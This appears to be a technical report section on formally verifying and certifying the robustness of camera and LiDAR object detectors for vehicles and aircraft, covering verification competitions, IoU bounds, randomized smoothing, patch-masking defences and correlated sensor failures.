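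When a property is falsified, the failure may never occur in service, because the counterexample may be a noise pattern that no camera would record. A verified property is only as reliable as the solver. SoundnessBench, a benchmark in the 2025 competition, hides a counterexample in every instance, so a solver that reports one as verified probably has a bug. NeuralSAT reported 12 of the 50 instances as verified, and CORA reported 18.

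Rounding makes some results ambiguous. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another. The 2026 competition therefore checked all counterexamples with fixed versions of the reference software (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A counterexample that violated the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ could not overturn another solver's proof. Such borderline cases matter for a vehicle because its onboard processor may round differently from the computer that produced the proof.

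Vibecheck, a solver that two researchers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, took second place in 2026. Kaulen and colleagues name as a longer-term goal that solvers should output proofs that a separate, simpler program could check. This would make trust in any solver's code less important.

### Why boxes are harder than classes

For a classifier, the property to prove is usually that the correct class scores higher than every other class. This compares two outputs at a time, so linear bounds can check it directly. For a detector, the score must stay high and the box must also stay close to the object.

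Intersection over union (IoU) is a ratio of areas, and calculating those areas involves multiplying lengths. Bounds on the four edges of a box therefore do not immediately give a bound on the IoU. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) solve this problem in *Verification for Object Detection* with a method called IBP IoU, or VerifIoU. An existing solver first calculates a range for each edge of the predicted box, and IBP IoU then converts these four ranges into a range for the IoU.

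Suppose the true box measures 100 × 100 pixels and each predicted edge stays within 5 pixels of the true one. An obvious approach is to bound the intersection and the union separately:

- The intersection is smallest when all four edges lie inside the true box, and then covers 90 × 90 = 8,100 square pixels.
- The predicted box is largest when all four edges lie outside the true box, and then covers 110 × 110 = 12,100.
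- The union equals both boxes minus their intersection, so it is at most 10,000 + 12,100 − 8,100 = 14,000.

This gives an IoU of at least 8,100 / 14,000 = 0.58. No box can have an IoU this low, because it would have to be the smallest and the largest at once. The same approach gives an upper limit of 1.23, although an IoU can never exceed 1.

The optimal method of Cohen and colleagues relies on a simple fact. If one edge moves away from its true position while the other three stay fixed, the IoU cannot rise. The lowest IoU therefore occurs when every edge is at one end of its range. Four edges with two ends each give 16 boxes, so the solver only has to calculate 16 values. Three of them are:

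| Predicted box | Intersection | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edges 5 pixels inside | 8,100 | 10,000 | 0.81 |
| All edges 5 pixels outside | 10,000 | 12,100 | 0.83 |
| Whole box 5 pixels too far right and 5 too high | 9,025 | 10,975 | 0.82 |

The remaining boxes also have an IoU above 0.81, so this is the exact minimum for the given ranges. If the application requires an IoU of 0.7, the optimal method proves the property but the separate bounds do not. If the ranges are so wide that the left edge could pass the right one, the method sets the minimum to zero.

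Even 0.81 may be lower than the real minimum, because the method treats the four edges as independent. If a change in brightness could only move the whole box sideways by up to 5 pixels, the real minimum would be 0.90. A result below the required IoU therefore does not show that the detector can fail.

### Experiments on runways

Cohen and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, tested the method on 40 synthetic images of an approach to Reykjavík's domestic airport. The images showed clear weather and a runway between 0.6 and 2 kilometres away. In these 256 × 256 pixel images, the true bounding boxes covered only 70 to 706 pixels.

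The table gives the share of images for which the solver proved an IoU of at least 0.5. Both columns use the same linear bounds for the network and differ only in how they bound the IoU.

| Permitted change | Separate bounds | Optimal method |
|---|---|---|
| Noise up to 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise up to 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| Noise up to 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness up to 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
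| Brightness up to 0.006 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| Brightness up to 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |

The optimal method added very little computing time compared with computing the network's bounds. The choice of bounds mattered just as much to the result, since plain interval bounds certified no images, even with the optimal method.

The permitted changes are extremely small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, noise of 0.0004 is about a tenth of the step between adjacent levels in an ordinary 256-level digital image. Rounding a value to the nearest level can change it by 0.002, five times as much. Detections can be proven to survive larger changes in brightness because a single number determines the change in all pixels.

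Distance from the runway also affected the result. In one image taken from far away, the guaranteed IoU fell to 0.34 with a brightness change of 0.002. Cohen and colleagues suggest either a safety net for such situations or training that rewards provable stability. They don't specify at what distance and with what IoU a detector must be stable. Landing specialists would have to decide that.

The network in these experiments is much simpler than an ordinary detector. It has three convolutional layers and always outputs one box, without a confidence score. The proofs therefore do not cover cases where a change to the image lowers the runway's score below the confidence threshold.

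Cohen and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier verification of a network that finds the runway's corners in the cropped image. The box detector passed on every image with noise up to 2 × 10⁻⁴, but the corner network did so only up to 10⁻⁸, so the two networks combined are limited to the lower value. Even this estimate is incomplete, because a small change to the image can also move the crop, and the earlier proofs covered only noise, brightness and contrast.

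### The YOLO benchmark

VNN-COMP includes a benchmark with confidence scores and many candidate boxes. The team behind the solver α,β-CROWN derived it from YOLOv2, an older detector, and replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one. The network takes a colour image of 52 × 52 pixels and outputs five boxes for each cell of a 13 × 13 grid, or 845 in total.

The property requires that, for every permitted change, at least one box still predicts the same object with a score above a preset threshold. Additional false boxes do not violate it. The description includes no minimum IoU.

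In 2025, four solvers obtained results on the 72 instances:

| Solver | Verified | Falsified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 71 | 0 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 61 | 0 | 11 |
| NeuralSAT | 52 | 0 | 20 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 32 |

NNV's lead calls for caution because the competition's totals do not separate results from its exact methods from those of its conformal prediction method, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. On another benchmark, with 200 instances of small everyday photographs, NNV reported 190 as verified, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 of NNV's claims conflicted with a counterexample. For the YOLO benchmark, the 61 proofs from α,β-CROWN are the safer figure.

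Those 61 proofs are a real advance on a network that outputs a single box, but they cover a favourable case. The α,β-CROWN team had trained the detector on deliberately disturbed images, which makes its outputs more stable. The benchmark's input is also small. The 640 × 640 pixel input in the YOLO26 example has 151 times as many pixels. A signal 12 pixels wide in a camera image 1,280 pixels wide would be only half a pixel wide in the benchmark's input.

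In 2026 at least half of the teams voted to include the benchmark in the main part of the competition. It still had 72 instances, with an average time limit of five minutes. A camera that takes ten pictures a second leaves a tenth of a second to process each one, so proofs of this kind belong in development.

#### What limits the size

The number of parameters is not the only obstacle. In 2025, α,β-CROWN decided all 18 instances for VGGNet16, a classifier with 138 million parameters, and verified 17 of them. Some of these instances allow only a single pixel to change. The number of inputs that can vary also matters, as two other benchmarks suggest:

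- In CCTSDB-YOLO, effectively only two input numbers vary. PyRAT and α,β-CROWN each decided all 39 instances, with 11 verified and 28 falsified.
- The Collins Aerospace benchmark has 1.2 million inputs, as many as a colour image of 640 × 640 pixels. The same two solvers falsified all six instances.

The second result shows that solvers can find a counterexample for a full-sized image. They may still be unable to complete a proof at that size, because finding one bad image is much easier than ruling out all of them. Certificates based on added random noise scale better, but they have a small chance of being wrong.

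#### Duplicate removal

Neither the runway experiments nor the YOLO benchmark includes non-maximum suppression (NMS), the step that deletes overlapping boxes. Cohen and colleagues leave it to future work. NMS is difficult to verify because a tiny change in two boxes' scores can reverse their order, and then the program keeps a different box.

Bounds on scores and boxes could still prove that a particular box survives NMS. The solver would have to show that every other candidate either always scores lower or always overlaps the box by less than the NMS limit. This would take 844 comparisons per box in the small YOLO network and 8,399 in YOLO26's dense mode.

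This condition is stricter than necessary. If two almost identical boxes lie on the same signal, the program can keep either one, but the solver could not prove that either survives. YOLO26's other mode needs no NMS, so a proof for it would avoid this step.

### Changes in light and viewpoint

Noise sets are convenient for solvers, but vehicles more often encounter changes that affect the whole image together. A uniform brightness change adds the same number to every pixel, and a contrast change multiplies every pixel by the same factor. Engineers can describe blur by gradually mixing the sharp image with a blurred copy. In each case only one number varies, so the solver can divide that number's range into small pieces.

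Proving that a detection survives a change of viewpoint is harder than proving that it survives noise. When a camera turns slightly, a pixel at the edge of a traffic sign can change from black to white. If the proof allowed every pixel to change that much, it would have to cover every possible image, and no useful detector could give the same detection on all of them.

Durand and colleagues, from the aircraft developer Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, address this problem for flat surfaces such as signs and runways. Two views of a flat surface are related by a homography, a formula that determines where each point of one view appears in the other:

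H = K (R − t nᵀ / d) K⁻¹

R describes how the camera turns and t how far it moves. The surface lies at distance d, and n is the direction perpendicular to it. K contains the camera's focal length and image centre. The calculation then has four steps:

1. For each pixel of the new view, find the point in the original photograph from which its value comes. This gives the pixel's value as a curve that depends on the camera's movement.
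2. Sample the curve and fit straight lines below and above it.
3. Move the lines outwards until the curve cannot cross them between the samples. A limit on the curve's steepness, called a Lipschitz constant, determines how far.
4. Pass the lines to a solver as the permitted range of each pixel.

For images of handwritten digits, the solver certified 76% when the camera could turn sideways by up to 1°, 25% at up to 5° and none at up to 10°. Two traffic-sign results were much worse:

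- Durand and colleagues could not certify a single image for networks that recognise German traffic signs. They allowed turns of up to 5° or movements of up to 1 metre, and 178 of the 600 attempts ended in a timeout.
- In VNN-COMP 2025, which used pixel noise, α,β-CROWN falsified 43 of 45 instances of traffic-sign recognition and verified none.

Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier that predicts whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. They certified 16% of the test images for movements of up to 10 centimetres, and 1% for rotations of up to 1°. An aircraft approaching at 60 metres per second covers 10 centimetres in less than two milliseconds. The classifier's developers had not trained it for robustness, and doing so could improve these figures.

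The classifier may still work on an image that has no certificate. The straight lines leave some room around each pixel's true curve, so the solver must also rule out failures on images that no camera movement would produce.

High success rates can also mislead if the permitted movement is tiny. α,β-CROWN verified 94 of 100 instances in VNN-COMP 2025's MetaRoom benchmark, which covers indoor camera movement. The benchmark's description gives 0.01 mm and 0.00025° as examples of the permitted movements.

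The homography also requires that the lens distortion is known and that nothing hides the surface as the camera moves. The formula holds for scenes of any shape if the camera only turns. When the camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift more than distant ones, so the formula cannot describe a scene with a pedestrian in front of a building.

### From one image to unseen images

A proof for one image usually doesn't cover the next image from a moving vehicle, because many pixels have changed by more than the limit used in the proof. Even separate proofs for a thousand photographs leave out images that fall between them.

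The share of certified images can support a statistical claim. If the solver certifies all of 299 independent images from operation, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence that it would certify more than 99% of such images. This claim is stronger than an ordinary test result in one respect, because each certificate covers a whole set of small changes to an image.

The vehicle cannot repeat these proofs in full during operation, because checking the IoU requires the true box, which is unknown at that point. A fast enough solver could still prove that the detector's output is stable, but not that it is correct.

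Another approach replaces the photograph with an image generator, a network that produces pictures from a few numbers. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, the generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates that distance using the picture, and the solver must determine whether the estimate stays close to the true value as all five inputs vary within small ranges. In 2025, three solvers decided all 21 instances, verifying 9 and falsifying 12. A similar benchmark varies the position and heading of a taxiing aircraft, and α,β-CROWN verified 59 of its 60 instances.

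Such proofs cover a continuous range of scenes instead of one photograph, but they apply only to pictures that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces fog or a half-hidden vehicle, the proof does not cover them. In the vehicle benchmark, the generated pictures measure at most 64 × 64 pixels.

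## Robustness certificates from added noise and from masking

Formal verification has to follow the calculation inside a network, which limits it to small detectors. Randomised smoothing and masking use only the detector's outputs, so they work with networks of any size. Smoothing runs the detector on many copies of an image with random noise added, and masking runs it on copies with parts blacked out. The certificate covers the combined output of all the runs, not the original detector, so the vehicle has to repeat these runs for every camera image.

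### The median of many noisy copies

Smoothing began with image classifiers. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the most common class. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) explains that large random changes "drown out" small deliberate ones. One of its classifiers provably kept the right class on 49% of the photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, for every change of L2 size below 0.5. The L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which here run from 0 to 1.

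Box coordinates are numbers, so the copies cannot vote on them. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, take the median of each coordinate over all noisy copies. If the image changes by an L2 size of less than ε, the new median lies between two percentiles of the original values:

p_low = Φ(−ε/σ) and p_high = Φ(ε/σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. For σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.25, the percentiles are Φ(−1) = 15.9% and Φ(1) = 84.1%.

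Suppose the left edge of a signal's box has a median position of 300 pixels, and its 15.9th and 84.1th percentiles are 296 and 305. In 84.1% of the noisy copies, the edge lies at or to the left of 305. When someone changes the image slightly, the noisy copies of the new image still largely resemble those of the old one. The share at or to the left of 305 can therefore fall by at most ε/σ = 1 standard deviation on the normal scale, from 84.1% to 50%. The median therefore stays at 305 or less and, by the same argument from the other side, at 296 or more.

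The mean would give a much weaker bound, because a few extreme values can shift it a long way. In an image 640 pixels wide with a mean position of 320, the corresponding bound only places the edge between 102 and 538, even if almost all copies agree.

Once all four edges have bounds, Chiang and colleagues calculate the lowest possible intersection over union (IoU) from the 16 extreme boxes, as in the formal proofs for runways. They treat the class as a fifth number and certify it only if its lower and upper bounds are equal.

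#### Lining up the boxes

A median of box coordinates is meaningful only if the boxes belong to the same object. A detector may list a car first and a pedestrian second in one noisy copy of the input, then reverse them in the next. The median over the first-listed boxes would then mix coordinates from the car and the pedestrian.

Chiang and colleagues therefore group the boxes by class and by which cell of a 3 × 3 grid contains each box's centre, then sort each group by position. A dog that appears in only some copies then does not affect the boxes for cars. If a group has fewer boxes in one copy than in another, the program fills the empty places with infinity. An infinite upper bound means the detection could disappear.

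Sorting by score without groups gave an average precision (AP) of 17.6%, and grouping and sorting by position raised it to 32.0%. Certified AP, which counts only detections that survive every permitted change, rose from 1.2% to 4.2%. Both versions first passed the noisy copies through a denoiser, a network that removes most of the noise. Without the denoiser, the best arrangement reached only 9.5% AP and 0.4% certified AP.

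#### What sampling adds

Nobody can calculate the exact percentiles, so Chiang and colleagues estimated them from 2,000 noisy copies of each image. With σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, the formula gives the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles, which are roughly the 150th and 1,850th of the sorted values. To be 99.999% confident in each bound, they had to use about the 100th and 1,900th values instead. An object must therefore appear in about 95% of the noisy copies before the certificate can rule out its disappearance.

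Each bound has a one in 100,000 probability of being wrong. A detection has ten bounds, two for each edge and two for the class, so the probability that at least one is wrong is at most one in 10,000. This probability concerns only the random noise and is not the detector's miss rate.

#### The cost in accuracy and running time

Chiang and colleagues tested three detectors on COCO's 5,000 validation images and required an IoU of 0.5:

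| Detector | Ordinary AP | AP with smoothing | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.7% | 31.9% | 4.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.3% | 30.5% | 1.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.5% | 29.9% | 1.5% |

Smoothing reduced YOLOv3's average precision on unchanged images by a third. The certified scores are low partly because the calculation assumes the largest possible number of false alarms and uses only five confidence thresholds. When the researchers attacked the smoothed detector, recall fell by only 1.1%. This suggests the detector is more robust than its certificate shows, although a stronger attack might have reduced recall further.

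The running time is the greater obstacle. A camera that takes ten pictures a second would require 20,000 detector runs a second. Classifiers typically need even more copies per certificate, tens or hundreds of thousands according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025).

Better denoisers do not necessarily solve the accuracy problem. *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) tested diffusion models, image generators that can also remove noise, by using them to denoise images before the vision network DINOv2 processed them. With strong noise, the smallest DINOv2 model's accuracy on photographs that had not been attacked fell from 94.9% to 80.6% after denoising. In one picture the denoiser removed a boat, which a detector would then miss. Weak noise preserved accuracy but did not protect against attacks adapted to the defence.

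### Camera and LiDAR together

A small L2 change cannot describe a car ahead that turns, because the turn changes many pixels and LiDAR points considerably. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, extend median smoothing to such changes for systems that combine a camera with LiDAR. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the range of movement into small steps, such as 0.1° of rotation, and generate the camera image and LiDAR points at each step.
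2. Add noise to both, with a separate standard deviation for each sensor, and calculate percentiles of the confidence score and box coordinates.
3. Use the smoothing bound to cover the positions between the steps.
4. Take the worst result over all steps as the bound for the whole range.

In the third step, the ratio ε/σ becomes

√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²)

M_x is the largest L2 distance between any camera image in the range and the nearest generated one, and M_p is the corresponding distance for the LiDAR points. Smaller steps reduce both distances and tighten the bound, but require more runs.

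Calculating these distances requires assuming that, within a very small step, no two images differ by more than the images at its ends. Huang and colleagues checked this on randomly chosen examples but did not prove it. They also bound the intersection and the union of the boxes separately, which can make the guaranteed IoU lower than necessary.

#### Results in simulation

The experiments used the driving simulator CARLA, with one vehicle ahead and camera images of only 64 × 87 pixels. They covered 62 scenes for rotation and 62 for changes in distance, all from the same 15 starting points, with different car colours and surroundings. Each rotation certificate took about 600,000 noisy samples and holds with 95% confidence.

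All four systems found the vehicle (confidence score of at least 0.8) and located it (IoU above 0.5) in every unchanged scene. The table shows the share of scenes with a certificate for rotations of up to 30° either way and for distances of 10 to 15 metres.

| System | Sensors | Found, rotation | Located, rotation | Found, distance | Located, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
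| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50% | 53% | 61% | 48% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only CLOCs has certificates for both properties. But the two percentages come from separate calculations, so the share of scenes in which CLOCs certifiably finds and locates a rotating vehicle could be anywhere from 3% to 50%.

Some of the zeros reflect real failures. Huang and colleagues searched rotations of up to 15° and found an angle in every scene at which FocalsConv placed the box badly. Other zeros come from loose bounds. MonoCon's box stayed accurate in 82% of scenes under a similar search of rotations up to 10°, yet none of the scenes received a certificate.

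Smoothing can also make a system worse. For rotations of up to 20°, it reduced the share of scenes in which CLOCs detected the vehicle at every tested angle from 100% to 50%. For rotations of up to 30°, however, smoothing raised that share from 3% to 50%.

The method needs an image of the same scene for every step of the movement. A camera on the road cannot produce these, so they come from a simulator, and the certificates depend on how closely the simulated images and LiDAR points resemble real ones.

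### Patches that hide objects

An attacker can print a pattern, called an adversarial patch, that makes a detector miss a nearby object. The patch can change a few pixels by any amount, whereas noise certificates cover only changes that are small in total. *DetectorGuard* (2021) presented the first provable defence against such attacks. The defence uses a robust image classifier to look for objects that the detector's boxes do not cover, and raises an alert if it finds one.

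Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, recover the hidden object instead of raising an alert:

1. Divide the image with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines. Black out the part on one side of each line, then the part on the other side, which gives 120 masked images.
2. Run an ordinary detector on the original and on all the masked images.
3. Discard a box from a masked image if more than 60% of it lies inside a box of the same class from the original image, since both probably show the same object.
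4. Merge the remaining boxes that overlap and add them to the output.

Wherever a single patch lies, some masks usually cover it completely. The attacker cannot influence the detector's output on images with those masks. If the detector finds the object in those images, the attacker can only try to remove the box in the third step, by creating a false box in the original image.

The proof shows that such a false box must still cover part of the object. Suppose the object covers 10,000 square pixels, and in a masked image the detector draws a box of 5,000 square pixels around the object's right half. The false box must cover more than 60% of that box, or 3,000 square pixels, and therefore more than 30% of the object. If 1,000 of the box's square pixels lay outside the object, the guarantee would fall to 20%.

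#### Certified recall

Certified recall is the share of all objects that the defence provably detects, whatever the patch looks like. The table compares both defences using the detector YOLOR and a square patch that covers 1% of the image. VOC, like COCO, is a dataset of everyday photographs. Xiang and colleagues set the thresholds so that recall without an attack was 80% on VOC and 60% on COCO.

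| Position of the patch | DetectorGuard, VOC | ObjectSeeker, VOC | DetectorGuard, COCO | ObjectSeeker, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 32.7% | 61.9% | 13.7% | 44.6% |
| Close to the object | 25.1% | 49.8% | 8.0% | 31.8% |
| On the object | 12.0% | 21.5% | 3.0% | 18.1% |

These figures do not cover the object's class. When ObjectSeeker must also certify the class, the figure for a patch on the object falls to 18.0% on VOC and 15.5% on COCO. The last row is the relevant one for a sticker on a sign or on clothing, because an attacker who can choose any position will put the patch on the object itself.

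ObjectSeeker can run without knowing the patch's size or shape, but each certificate applies to a stated size and shape. Increasing the patch from 1% to 10% of the image hardly changed certified recall when the patch lay beside the object, but it lowered certified recall when the patch lay on the object. In a test with 200 VOC images and two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image, only 5.1% of objects had a certificate against patches placed on them.

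Even a patch covering 1% of the image is large compared with a distant object. In a 640 × 640 pixel image, it measures 64 × 64 pixels and can completely cover a signal 6 pixels wide, which no detector could then find.

The tables also define "detected" generously, counting any overlap with the object, so a box on a pedestrian's foot counts, and so does a box around the whole image. That may be enough to make a car slow down, but not to locate the pedestrian. ObjectSeeker does not protect against patches that create false alarms.

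ObjectSeeker lowers ordinary AP by only about one percentage point, but it needs 121 detector runs per image. Xiang and colleagues report that it processes 25 VOC images per second with eight graphics processors and other optimisations. DetectorGuard only doubles the computing time, but it raised false alerts on 5.2% of unattacked VOC images and 2.4% of unattacked COCO images. At ten images per second, even the lower rate would produce a false alert about every four seconds.

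### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

Recent progress has mostly concerned classifiers. *LipSSD* (2026), a study on making detectors harder to attack, still cites median smoothing, with its 2,000 runs, in its overview of certified detection. Its other examples are the IoU proofs for runways and a runway detector that Nirala and Sarkar certified with interval bounds on 128 × 128 pixel images. Neither provides a newer certified score for a general detector on everyday photographs. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still presents ObjectSeeker as a certified defence against patches.

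*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, November 2026) uses 36 masks with a traffic-sign classifier, applied alone and in pairs to give 666 masked versions of each image. If the classifier recognises the sign in all of them, no square patch covering up to 2.4% of the image can change the final answer.

An ordinary classifier achieved this for only 4.8% of the signs, because a mask over the centre hides the number or symbol. Training on masked images raised the share to 60.0%. On unchanged images, accuracy with the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

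The improvement may depend on cues that don't work on other roads. Signs for 30, 50 and 80 km/h look the same when a mask hides the digits, so if the trained classifier still tells them apart, it must rely on something other than the number, perhaps the background. The certificate also assumes that a detector has already found and cropped the sign.

*CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation needed for masking with classifiers, so that it grows only in proportion to the number of masks. The paper leaves patches of unknown size to future work. *MRCert* (2026) describes a weaker guarantee from earlier research, in which the program raises a warning if any single mask changes the classifier's output. Such a warning alerts the vehicle to a problem but does not identify the sign.

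### Rain, dirt, glare and wear

The L2 budget of 0.36 in Chiang's experiments is far smaller than most natural changes to an image. Rounding a colour image of 640 × 640 pixels to 256 levels produces an L2 change of about 1.25, more than three times the budget. A dirt spot of 10 × 10 pixels that darkens every value by 0.5 produces a change of 8.7, or 24 times the budget.

Natural changes also affect many pixels together, and robustness to noise does not reliably carry over to them. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) found that certified classifiers withstand fine-grained noise well but do surprisingly poorly when brightness varies gradually across the image. According to *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (2022), classifiers trained to resist attacks also handle noise well but fail in fog or when contrast changes.

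A model that withstands natural changes to an image can still be vulnerable to deliberate ones. In experiments by Belousov and colleagues, blur lowered DINOv2's accuracy only from 94.9% to 94.5%, but an attack that changed each pixel value by at most 3 of 255 levels reduced it to zero. Engineers therefore need separate evidence of robustness to each kind of change.

Patch certificates match some real hazards more closely because they allow any content inside the patch. A mud splash, leaf or sticker can count as a patch if it affects only one region of the permitted size. The certificates do not cover effects that extend beyond that region. Raindrops usually cover several regions, glare often lowers the contrast of the whole image as well as hiding part of it, and wear can fade an entire sign.

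Other certificates cover image changes that more closely match natural hazards. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) extends certificates to every mixture of a clean image and chosen altered versions, such as one with dust on the lens. These certificates do not cover movement of the camera or the object. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to blur and other image transformations, but for classifiers rather than detectors. With either approach, engineers must still show that the altered images resemble what their camera will record.

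#### Reasons to certify anyway

Deliberate attacks are the clearest reason to want a certificate. Saxena and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to a defence routinely break it if it lacks a proof. A certificate holds against every patch of the kind it covers, including ones nobody has designed yet.

Whether such attacks matter depends on the use. In its example, *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) treats them as irrelevant and instead calls for evidence on sensor noise, poor lighting, dust, droplets, lens defects, weather and partly hidden objects. In 2020, Chiang and colleagues knew of no attacks outside experiments. A railway with fenced tracks may have good reason to exclude printed patches from consideration, but anyone can put a sticker on a road sign.

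Certification can also expose weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. Average precision on unchanged scenes did not reveal that FocalsConv would misplace a car turned by 15° or less. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that coordinated changes to the LiDAR points can mislead current detectors even about nearby objects, so engineers cannot assume that small changes are harmless.

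A patch certificate could be direct evidence of robustness to windscreen dirt if inspections showed that the dirt covers at most one region of 1% of the image. Engineers would then need the certified recall for the objects that matter on their route, with the patch in the worst position. On VOC, certified recall with the patch in the worst position was 18.0%, too low to support a claim that the detector will find a partly covered signal.

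## Combining frames, sensors and independent checks

A detector that misses one object in ten can be part of a system that misses far fewer, if the system finds the missed objects in another way. Engineers can run the detector on several successive images, add a second network or sensor, stop the vehicle when the outputs look doubtful, or check each detection against fixed rules. How much safety these measures add depends on how often they and the detector fail on the same object.

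### Votes over successive images

If misses are independent and occur at a rate of 0.1 per image, Pai's warning system, which votes over 12 images, misses a "No Entry" sign with probability 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴.

Now suppose that one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses it in every image. The probability of not confirming a sign becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 5 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.05 × 10⁻³

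This is five times the budget. A vote over 100 images would not help, because the network would miss the faded sign in all 100. The miss rate per image would rise only from 10% to 10.09%.

To stay within the budget, the system can have at most one such sign in about 6,700. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 20,000 signs without a failure, while testing the whole function directly takes 14,978 encounters. So the vote can make failures rarer, but it does not reduce the amount of evidence required.

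Misses can also come in runs that last for only part of an encounter. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker, a program that follows objects from image to image, drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If misses are independent and occur at a rate of 0.1, the probability of 14 in a row is 10⁻¹⁴. If the average miss rate is still 0.1 but each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability of missing the vehicle in all 14 images of a given series is 0.1 × 0.9¹³, or 2.5%.

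### The floor set by shared causes

The faded sign is an instance of a general limit. Let a channel be one source of detections, such as a camera with its network, and let c be the probability that some shared cause makes every channel miss the object. Let q be the probability that the system fails when no such cause is present. Then

P(system fails) = c + (1 − c) q ≥ c

Engineers can bring q as close to zero as they like by adding channels or images, but this lowers c only if a new channel can find objects that none of the others can detect.

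Most causes are less absolute than a faded sign. Rain makes a miss more likely without making it certain. For two channels A and B, let θ_A and θ_B be their miss probabilities in a given situation, and p_A and p_B the averages over all situations. If the channels fail independently within each situation, then

P(both miss) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive when both channels find the same situations difficult. Suppose two similar networks each miss 1% of objects in the easiest 90% of situations and 50% in the rest. Each misses 5.9% overall, so multiplying the averages gives a 0.35% probability that both miss. The true probability is 2.5%, about seven times as high.

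Researchers studying conventional software met this problem decades ago, when engineers hoped that several teams writing the same program would make different mistakes. The 2014 survey *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* describes a statistical model of coincident errors that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts an experiment with 24 programs that each failed at least occasionally, and that failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The paper also cites later work by Hatton, who found that using several versions can still be worthwhile even when their failures are not independent.

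Channels that work in different ways can do better because their covariance can be small or even negative. For example, low sun can blind a camera while a radar still measures distances correctly. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that using different sensors does not protect against faults that corrupt or delay the data before the system combines them, such as a frozen image. Sensor wear combined with an outside disturbance is also hard to detect, because the result can look like ordinary clutter in the scene.

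#### Choosing the voting rule

A system with several channels also needs a rule for disagreements. The table assumes three channels, each of which misses 10% of objects and raises a false alarm 1% of the time when no object is present. In the last column, 1% of objects cannot be detected by any channel, and each channel's overall miss rate is still 10%.

| Report an object if | Missed, independent channels | False alarms, independent channels | Missed, 1% shared |
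|---|---|---|---|
| Any channel detects it | 0.1% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| At least two detect it | 2.8% | 0.03% | 3.3% |
| All three detect it | 27.1% | 0.0001% | 25.6% |

Accepting a detection from any channel gives the fewest misses and the most false alarms. Shared causes of misses also affect this rule the most, raising its miss rate elevenfold here while hardly changing that of the majority vote.

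### How often detectors and sensors fail together

Two studies from October 2026 allow a comparison between the real overlap in misses and the overlap expected if misses were independent. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a LiDAR detector separately on the same scenes from the driving dataset nuScenes. For each of 187,544 labelled objects, they recorded whether each detector found it. The last column below shows the product of the two miss rates.

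| Distance from the car | Camera missed | LiDAR missed | Both missed | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

The camera and LiDAR miss some of the same objects partly because distant objects are small in the image and return few laser points. But even within 10 metres, the two sensors missed the same object 1.8 times as often as they would have if their misses were independent. Adding LiDAR at that range cut the camera's misses by a factor of 3.6, compared with the 6.4 expected under independence.

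The two sensors complement each other for some objects. Of the traffic cones, 16.8% were found only by the camera, compared with 2.9% of the trucks. But both detectors missed 82% of the pedestrians who were far away and returned few laser points.

These miss rates are much higher than a vehicle's would be in a dangerous encounter, because they include objects in every direction and at long range, each judged at a single moment. Cao and colleagues found, by swapping the networks, that better detectors also reduce joint misses. Their analysis leaves out weather and light, so it cannot show which joint misses happened in heavy rain.

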